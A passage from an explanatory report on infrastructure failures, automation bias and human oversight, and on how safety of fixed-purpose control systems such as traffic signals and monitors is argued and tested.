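where zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is what the meter would show if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The sum resembles the one for fitting a load forecaster, but a state estimator does not learn from past data. MISO's normally solved the problem afresh every five minutes. Other software then tested whether the network could survive the loss of another line or power station.

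The calculation needs a correct list of the lines in service. Suppose two identical lines between the same substations carry 500 megawatts each. If one fails, the meters might read 1,000 and 0, and no set of voltages can produce those readings on two working lines. MISO's estimator had this problem twice that day, each time because it did not automatically receive the status of a line that had gone out.

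| Time | FirstEnergy | MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | State estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:07 | | Analyst has fixed it by hand but forgets to switch automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives | |
| 14:41 | Main alarm server fails and a backup takes over | Staff have just noticed the missing runs, but the estimator fails again |
| 14:54 | Backup fails | |
| 15:05 | First major line hits a tree | |
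| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | Second line hits a tree | |
| 15:41 | Third line hits a tree | Estimator works again when staff run it by hand |
| 15:42 | IT staff learn that the alarms are down | |
| 16:04 | | Estimator is fully back on automatic |
| 16:06 | Lines begin to fail in a cascade | |

The alarm software had stalled on a single alarm while new data piled up behind it. Engineers can set up an alarm system to warn operators when it fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning, so its operators took the silence to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly gone out, the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The IT staff received automatic pages when the servers failed but did not tell the control room. After the restart, they did not check with the operators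 that alarms were coming through.

The three lines short-circuited because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, not because of software. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their rated load at the time. But after the first line was lost, the network could no longer safely withstand another failure, and the operators did not know that they had an hour in which to act.

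The server failures also stopped the control software that automatically matched power station output to demand, but this does not appear to have affected the blackout. The loss of the alarms mattered far more, although they did not control any equipment.

### The 2023 flight plan failure

On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the United Kingdom. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. NATS, the main provider of British air traffic control, uses software to find the part of each route that lies in British airspace and pass it to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the failure.

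Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, had added extra waypoints to the plan, as it normally does. NATS's software found where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates did not. The next was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, much earlier on the route. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

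The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers intended. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. All automatic processing stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

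Restoring the system took almost six hours. The plan stayed at the front of a queue, which sent it again each time engineers reconnected the software. It was a public holiday, so the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The company estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

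The outage caused no reported safety incidents. NATS defends the shutdown, saying that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were corrupt, and that controllers rely on accurate data to keep aircraft apart. This is a good reason to stop the main system, but a poor reason to give the same plan to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented that.

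NATS had asked for software that could cope with duplicate waypoint names, but Frequentis Comsoft missed this requirement when writing the code. Both companies argue that testing could not reasonably have found the problem, and NATS points out that the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it. That record is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that has handled n independent cases without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 15 million plans, that limit is one failure in 5 million, or one every 20 months at roughly 3 million plans a year.

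Some of the 15 million plans were processed before a major rewrite of the software in 2021, so they are weak evidence about the version that failed. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have sent the plan to staff and carried on. That version contained a separate check, unknown to NATS, that could recognise the route as nonsense, and the rewrite left it out. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the rewrite because it thought the change unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

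### Why identical backups fail together

NATS's main and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event disables several units that are supposed to back each other up. At FirstEnergy, the problem passed to the backup server even more directly, because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there.

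A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two units is out of action for a share p of the time, and a share β of that time comes from causes that stop both. Then both are out for a share of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each of two identical units is down one-thousandth of the time (p = 0.001) and they have no causes of failure in common, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the downtime comes from shared causes (β = 0.1), the figure rises to about 53 minutes. Adding a third identical unit would barely help, since the shared causes would stop that one too. In practice, β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare.

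An identical backup still protects against broken hardware, its main purpose according to NATS and Frequentis Comsoft. To protect against software flaws, a company can have two programs written separately. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it too expensive for flight plans. It knew of no other air traffic provider that did so.

NATS also calculated that entering 80 per cent of the plans by hand would require about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. Given the cost of the 2023 failure, this expense would be worthwhile only if the extra staff prevented an outage of that size at least once every seven to nine years. More typing would also mean more errors, and the review panel agreed that the expense was not justified. Setting aside a plan that has already stopped one system would be much cheaper.

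Water plants can have the same weakness. In Taipei, the dose and its safety limits both depended on one turbidity sensor. An independent safety layer, a simple separate device that blocks dangerous outputs, avoids this weakness only if it does not rely on the same sensor reading.

### Maroochy and Oldsmar

In 2000 a man who had worked for the contractor on a new sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, repeatedly interfered with its pumping stations, causing raw sewage to run into parks and waterways. The commonly cited size of the spill is about 800,000 litres, or roughly 210,000 US gallons. Infosecurity Magazine puts it at millions of gallons, but in an article that promotes security software. The attacker had suitable equipment and knew the system from his job, so he did not need to defeat a sophisticated control algorithm.

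Oldsmar, a small city in Florida, became an even better-known case. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had remotely raised the lye setting at the city's water plant from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and reversed the change at once. Two years later, the former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

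Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence about hackers, but if the reported figures are right, it shows that the plant's system accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. A fixed upper limit on the dose would have guarded against both intruders and employee mistakes.

### Attackers with AI

The cases that drew most attention in 2026 involved attackers using AI, rather than AI running the plant. In January an unidentified attacker broke into the computers of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The intrusion was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that researchers at another security company, Gambit Security, later recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. The material showed that the attacker had used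 two commercial language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, for much of the work.

Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operational technology as a potentially critical target without the attacker pointing to it. The attempt to get from the office network into the plant's systems failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised them. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the models invented no new ways to attack industrial equipment but greatly sped up the use of known ones. Dragos sells industrial security and gains from alarming findings, so its report that the attempt failed is somewhat more believable.

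In April, Bloomberg (2026) reported a government warning that attackers linked to Iran were targeting drinking water and energy systems in the United States. TechRadar reported that an attack in July reached the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed signs of Iranian involvement.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory published by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA in August 2026, is the clearest official account of AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against internet-accessible controllers that were outdated or otherwise poorly protected. They judged that AI had sharply reduced the skill and time needed to write such programs.

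The U.S. agencies that issued the advisory on attacks against Siemens S7 PLCs judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. The advisory is strong evidence of the attackers' intent and growing ability, but not of physical damage.

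On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without details, outsiders cannot tell how many of these attacks reached physical equipment and how many only stole data.

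The controllers in the August advisory run ladder logic, which counts as AI only in the broadest sense. A utility can therefore face attackers who use AI even if it uses none itself. Protecting AI that a utility installs in its own plant is a different task. International cyber agencies issued a guide to it in December 2025, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. It includes watching for bad data, drift and, if the plant uses a language model, weaknesses specific to such models.

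### Old controllers and small staffs

An attacker who can change a controller's settings directly can send the wrong command to a pump, whether a neural network or a fixed formula chose the original dose. A learned model can make an intrusion more likely if it needs more sensors and data connections, because each connection is a possible way in.

Attackers often gain access easily. The Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) repeats an official assessment that relatively unsophisticated groups were getting into control equipment through poorly secured remote connections. Remote access lets a contractor fix a pump station without driving there, but NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners whose contractors have such access may not realise that their systems are exposed.

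Updating old controllers is slower than updating office computers. The agencies recommend testing every update before installing it, and an update may not work with a plant's other equipment. They also advise listing every controller, separating the plant from the office network and monitoring traffic between machines. John Watters, who runs a security company, told SC Media that a typical Midwestern utility has no specialist team for this, only one IT person who handles everything from email to the plant's controllers. He has services to sell, but the staffing problem is plausible. Even NATS, which had four levels of engineering support, needed almost six hours to recover from one bad message.

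Benny Czarny, who heads another security company, agreed in Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes attacks on industrial controllers easier, but argued that the main lesson is to remove attackers' route to critical systems. The evidence from 2026 supports this. AI helped the Monterrey attacker find a promising target but not break into it, and the August campaign looked for controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. For a small utility, closing an unnecessary remote connection would probably reduce the risk more than replacing its dosing software.

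### Failures that nobody investigates

Investigators are good at establishing causes after a disaster. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had transcripts of control-room telephone calls and could simulate the network with and without each failed line. It could show that losing a power station on Lake Erie at 13:31 was critical, whereas one line failure in southern Ohio mattered only because it disrupted MISO's state estimator.

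The same methods reveal much less about near misses. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed on earlier occasions, and staff mentioned this to investigators only after the blackout. If a stalled alarm program leads to a blackout once in 200 times, investigators study that one case in detail, and the other 199 may leave only a note in a maintenance log. Those 199 cases could show which habits or safeguards kept the power on.

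Deliberate attacks are even harder to count. A utility may never notice an intruder who only looks around, and it may choose not to disclose one it does notice. Other events look like attacks but are not. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States, including an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, began around the time the FBI warned about an AI hacking tool. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked the outages to the tool. A list of attacks compiled in 2022 from news reports would have included Oldsmar and left out every utility whose intruder went unnoticed.

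## Human oversight: evidence from experiments

Experiments and a few field studies have tried to measure directly how often people catch errors. Investigations into blackouts or false debts cannot show this, because they start from errors that nobody caught in time.

The main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They can act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system gave no alert. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

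### Losing practice

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for doubting human oversight in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator. The operator then has to handle the rare, hard cases without the practice that routine work would have provided.

Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot in both directions. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. That expert will usually have to take over when something is already wrong. Comparing beginners with experts does not show how quickly experts lose their skill, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

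Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, which FirstEnergy's operators could not do in 2003.

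A good controller can also hide a fault. If a dosing pump is wearing out, feedback may keep raising the pump's speed and hold the chlorine reading steady until the pump reaches its maximum speed. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to warn of unusual adjustments. She also suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Staff at the Haining waterworks got this kind of practice during the trial because they ran the second treatment line themselves.

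### Following wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Correct suggestions may account for part of the difference by improving the other ratings.

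Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives a cleaner measure of the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

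The 38 spoiled answers are about 7 per cent of all 560 assessments. This share understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the total also includes cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Reviewers may therefore let errors through if approving takes one click and rejecting takes five minutes, even if they are free to reject anything.

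Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the study does not show that training caused the difference.

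### Following advice selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, and did not find it. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

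The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers call this selective adherence.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more aware of discrimination. The scandal may also have made them more careful about how they answered.

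These experiments tested whether people trust a machine more than an expert, so they would not detect people trusting both too much. In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

Police officers can also be selective about which recommendations they follow. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well reject a bad recommendation that surprises them, but they will find it hard to catch one that confirms a prejudice.

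A larger experiment suggests that people can ignore an AI's useful advice and still be influenced by its bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had help from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the second could lead them to discriminate.

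Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory one led them to favour men. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the advice.

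### Call screeners and miscalculated scores

Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The highest-risk cases were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

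For some time, the software misread certain facts about families as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. If staff had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

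Staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Later findings supported these choices. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

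Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls overall, so the label may still have led to some unnecessary investigations of families. However, many of the mislabelled calls probably had fairly high correct scores too.

There is no sign that the staff recognised the software fault itself. They seem to have judged individual families differently from the score because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to staff having time to read those records, freedom to disagree with the score and earlier experience of deciding without one. People hired after 2016 would lack that experience, which is the loss Bainbridge feared.

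The researchers could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered most. The tool did not explain its scores, so they could not tell whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the facts used in each score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

### Rare failures

In a laboratory, researchers can control how often the advice is wrong, but they cannot easily reproduce years of routine work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. If a real system failed once in 10,000 cases, participants would have to work through about 120,000 cases to encounter 12 failures.

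Frequent system errors in experiments probably make participants more alert than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In this respect, experiments may underestimate automation bias.

Experiments may overestimate automation bias where participants have little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The radiologists are an exception, although no patient's treatment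 depended on their answers.

Field studies are more realistic than experiments, but researchers could not ethically give child-welfare staff false scores on purpose. They have to wait for a fault like the one in Allegheny County and for an agency willing to disclose it. Simulator exercises with experienced staff are a reasonable compromise, though participants usually expect something to go wrong.

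### Green's objection and the reply

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, others require that people can override the computer, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. All of them assume that people can reliably correct an algorithm, which Green argues most evidence contradicts. Requiring human review can then make things worse by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt.

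Green's example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decision, and that if it can change one, the judge's discretion has not removed the risk that the score is wrong.

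Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) finds a similar reliance on human oversight in the register entry for Avola, a tool that supports benefit decisions. The entry emphasises that caseworkers have the final say, although they may see the software as objective and hesitate to contradict it.

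The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a randomised field trial of 4,681 cases, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). In the trial, child-welfare teams of about five people decided which reports to investigate. For a random share of families, the teams could consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss other facts, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams using it, but they could not test this because the law required human decisions.

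The trial shows that a score can help people make better decisions, but it did not test whether they would notice a faulty one. The result is consistent with Green's position that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should produce evidence that their form of oversight works, publish it and win public approval. An agency could offer a trial like this one as evidence. Given the mixed results elsewhere, the burden of proof seems to belong on the agency.

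### What reviewers need

Oversight seems most likely to work when reviewers have time, authority to disagree, feedback on their decisions and information that does not come from the system. Authority alone is not enough. American judges may override risk scores, but Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Formal authority may also have little effect in practice. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness.

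Those professionals also said they needed feedback on whether their decisions were right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such feedback is easiest to give where somebody can measure the result, as Boston's engineers can when they change a signal. Where people disagree about what a fair decision would have been, it is hard even to show that a reviewer relied too much on the AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove such overreliance for now.

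Whether reviewers have enough time is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a control room receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and each takes 3 minutes to check properly:

200 × 3 = 600 minutes = 10 hours.

If breaks, handovers and other duties leave six hours for review, one person cannot properly check 200 alerts that need three minutes each. The reviewer can check 120 properly and skip 80, or spend 1.8 minutes on each of the 200. A log that marks all 200 as reviewed will not show which of these happened.

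Two reviewers could handle the total number of alerts, but not necessarily a sudden burst. Together they can check 40 alerts an hour. If a storm brings 100 in one hour, 60 will still be waiting at the end of it. Clearing that queue will take more than two hours if the other 100 alerts are spread over the rest of the shift. An operator who needs to respond within minutes has to staff for the storm, or have equipment that can safely shut down or hold its last good setting in the meantime. Staff also have to practise manual control within the same hours.

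Better alarm design can reduce the work. If the 200 alerts come from 40 events that each set off five alerts, grouping them by cause leaves 40 checks. At 5 minutes each, these still take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce the number of alerts, but the system would miss more real faults.

Managers also need to know whether reviewers are really checking the alerts. Accuracy is a poor measure, because if only 2 of the 200 alerts need action, someone who dismisses them all is right 99 per cent of the time. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system is no better, because a quota would encourage pointless overrides. Bainbridge warned against making the live system fail on purpose, since operators would stop trusting it, so managers should test people on a simulator. They could also have reviewers check ten randomly chosen cases without an alert in each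 shift. At 3 minutes each, this would take half an hour and give reviewers some chance of finding faults that had not triggered an alert.

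## How a fixed-purpose system is shown to be safe

Because reviewers miss errors, engineers responsible for a junction or waterworks try not to rely on someone noticing a fault in time. They add equipment that blocks the dangerous outcome, then gather evidence that it will work. This is a large part of assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe and used lawfully.

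Engineers call the written argument that a system is safe a safety case. Under a common definition, used in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a safety case covers a given application in a given operating environment. A case for a signal controller at a town crossroads does not cover the same controller at a railway crossing. Safety cases are limited in this way because, according to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

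To build the argument, engineers define the use and setting, list the hazards and decide how often each may happen. They then show what prevents each hazard and how often that protection fails. Once the system is running, they keep checking that their assumptions hold.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. It assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often the function may fail dangerously. The limit is set per demand for functions that have to act once a year or less, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The table gives the limit for each level.

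| Level | Rare demands | Frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |

A guide by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the limits per demand. Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)* gives the same hourly limits for SIL 1 to 3 under a related standard for machinery, and applies them to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start. For software, IEC 61508 mainly prescribes stricter methods of design, review and testing at each higher level. A supplier can therefore develop a program to SIL 3 without measuring how often it fails.

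The standard also requires the safety argument to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at a rate of at least once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless the system itself meets IEC 61508. Designers who need a lower rate usually add a separate protective device.

### Three layers at a traffic signal

An adaptive traffic signal relies for safety on parts that are simpler than its optimiser. The optimiser, such as SCOOT, may propose any timing, but the controller in the roadside cabinet enforces minimum green times and the clearance time between one green and the next. A separate conflict monitor checks the voltages that feed the lamps and takes over if crossing streams get green together.

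| Hazard | Protection |
|---|---|
| Crossing streams both get green | Controller, then conflict monitor |
| Green ends almost as soon as it starts | Minimum green in the controller |
| Next green starts before the junction is clear | Clearance time in the controller; some monitors also check it |
| An approach has no working red | Conflict monitor |

Clearance time depends on the size of the junction. A car travelling at 10 metres a second needs 2.5 seconds to cross 25 metres, so if it enters at the last moment, the next stream of traffic should wait at least that long. No equipment in the cabinet can stop a driver who ignores a red light, so the safety case has to deal with that risk separately.

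When the monitor senses a malfunction, it makes the signals flash. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red, which American drivers treat as a stop sign, on every approach. This slows traffic, but no driver goes through on a green light shown in error.

SCOOT has no specific safety features of its own, according to the University of Leeds' *Urban traffic control systems*. Its version history supports the decision to put the safety limits elsewhere. TRL Software's *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique* lists the faults corrected in a 2016 release, more than 35 years after the first street trials. A stage is the part of the cycle in which one set of traffic streams has green. The offset optimiser could make a stage shorter than its minimum or longer than its maximum, the split optimiser could sometimes cut a stage below its minimum,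 and a stage could overrun after giving priority to a bus. Another fault appeared only in the customers' version, because the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, handled one expression differently in the developers' test version.

If the controller enforces a minimum green time, such faults are much less dangerous, because the controller will not run a two-second green even if the optimiser requests one. A stage that runs past its maximum mostly wastes drivers' time.

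The layers also make the failure rate easier to estimate. Suppose a controller orders conflicting greens once in ten years and its monitor misses 1 conflict in 100. Drivers at that junction would face conflicting greens once in 1,000 years. In a city with 1,000 such junctions, this would happen about once a year. If the city will tolerate it only once in ten years, it needs a monitor that misses no more than 1 conflict in 1,000, or a controller that fails a tenth as often. The same arithmetic applies to American signals, although they follow their own equipment standards.

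This multiplication is valid only if the monitor and the controller fail independently. A monitor that read the controller's commands would not detect a short circuit that lit the wrong lamp. A monitor that read the lamp voltages would, although lightning could still damage both devices.

Monitors fail too, so technicians test them. WSDOT (2024), Washington State's transport department, describes a bench test that simulates conflicting greens and power supply failures. Each monitor has a programming card that records which signals may be green together. Technicians replace this card with a laboratory card during the test and put the original back afterwards. The test therefore checks the monitor but would not reveal that the original card was wrong for its junction.

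A field test can catch that mistake. In Toronto Transportation's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), a technician steps the signals through their sequence and applies voltage to every display that conflicts with the current one, while a police officer directs traffic. The procedure warns that a monitor may still pass if its voltage thresholds are faulty or it behaves erratically in extreme temperatures, so a city needs both tests.

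### How much testing can prove

Suppose each trial of a system has the same probability p of failure. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to make this chance no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 conflict in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss, which a test bench could probably run in a day. SIL 3 requires a controller to have less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and showing this takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. If one miss or failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 470 trials for the monitor or 47 million hours for the controller.

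Running many copies at once shortens the wait. Ten thousand controllers would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months. These hours can be combined only if all the controllers run the same software in similar conditions and operators notice and report every dangerous failure. A software update can invalidate the record, as NATS discovered after its flight planning software was rewritten.

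Aviation needs much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected time to see one failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. For one experimental program, the trend reached the required rate only after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

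The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together in about three of every trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than you would expect if failures were independent. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together takes as long as testing one highly reliable program, so voting does not save testing time. It may still make a system safer, even if nobody can prove by how much.

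Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* reports that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate such rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also states that this can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

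In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) defends measuring reliability where possible, arguing that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He shows that quantification can work in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, because many public systems need only moderate reliability from any single part.

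Nobody can test the SCOOT optimiser on every traffic pattern it might receive, but a simple safety layer is manageable to test. A monitor that watches 16 signals has 120 pairs to check, so a technician can try them all. Engineers therefore get most of their safety evidence from testing the monitor and judge the optimiser mainly on delay.

### Standards for learned components

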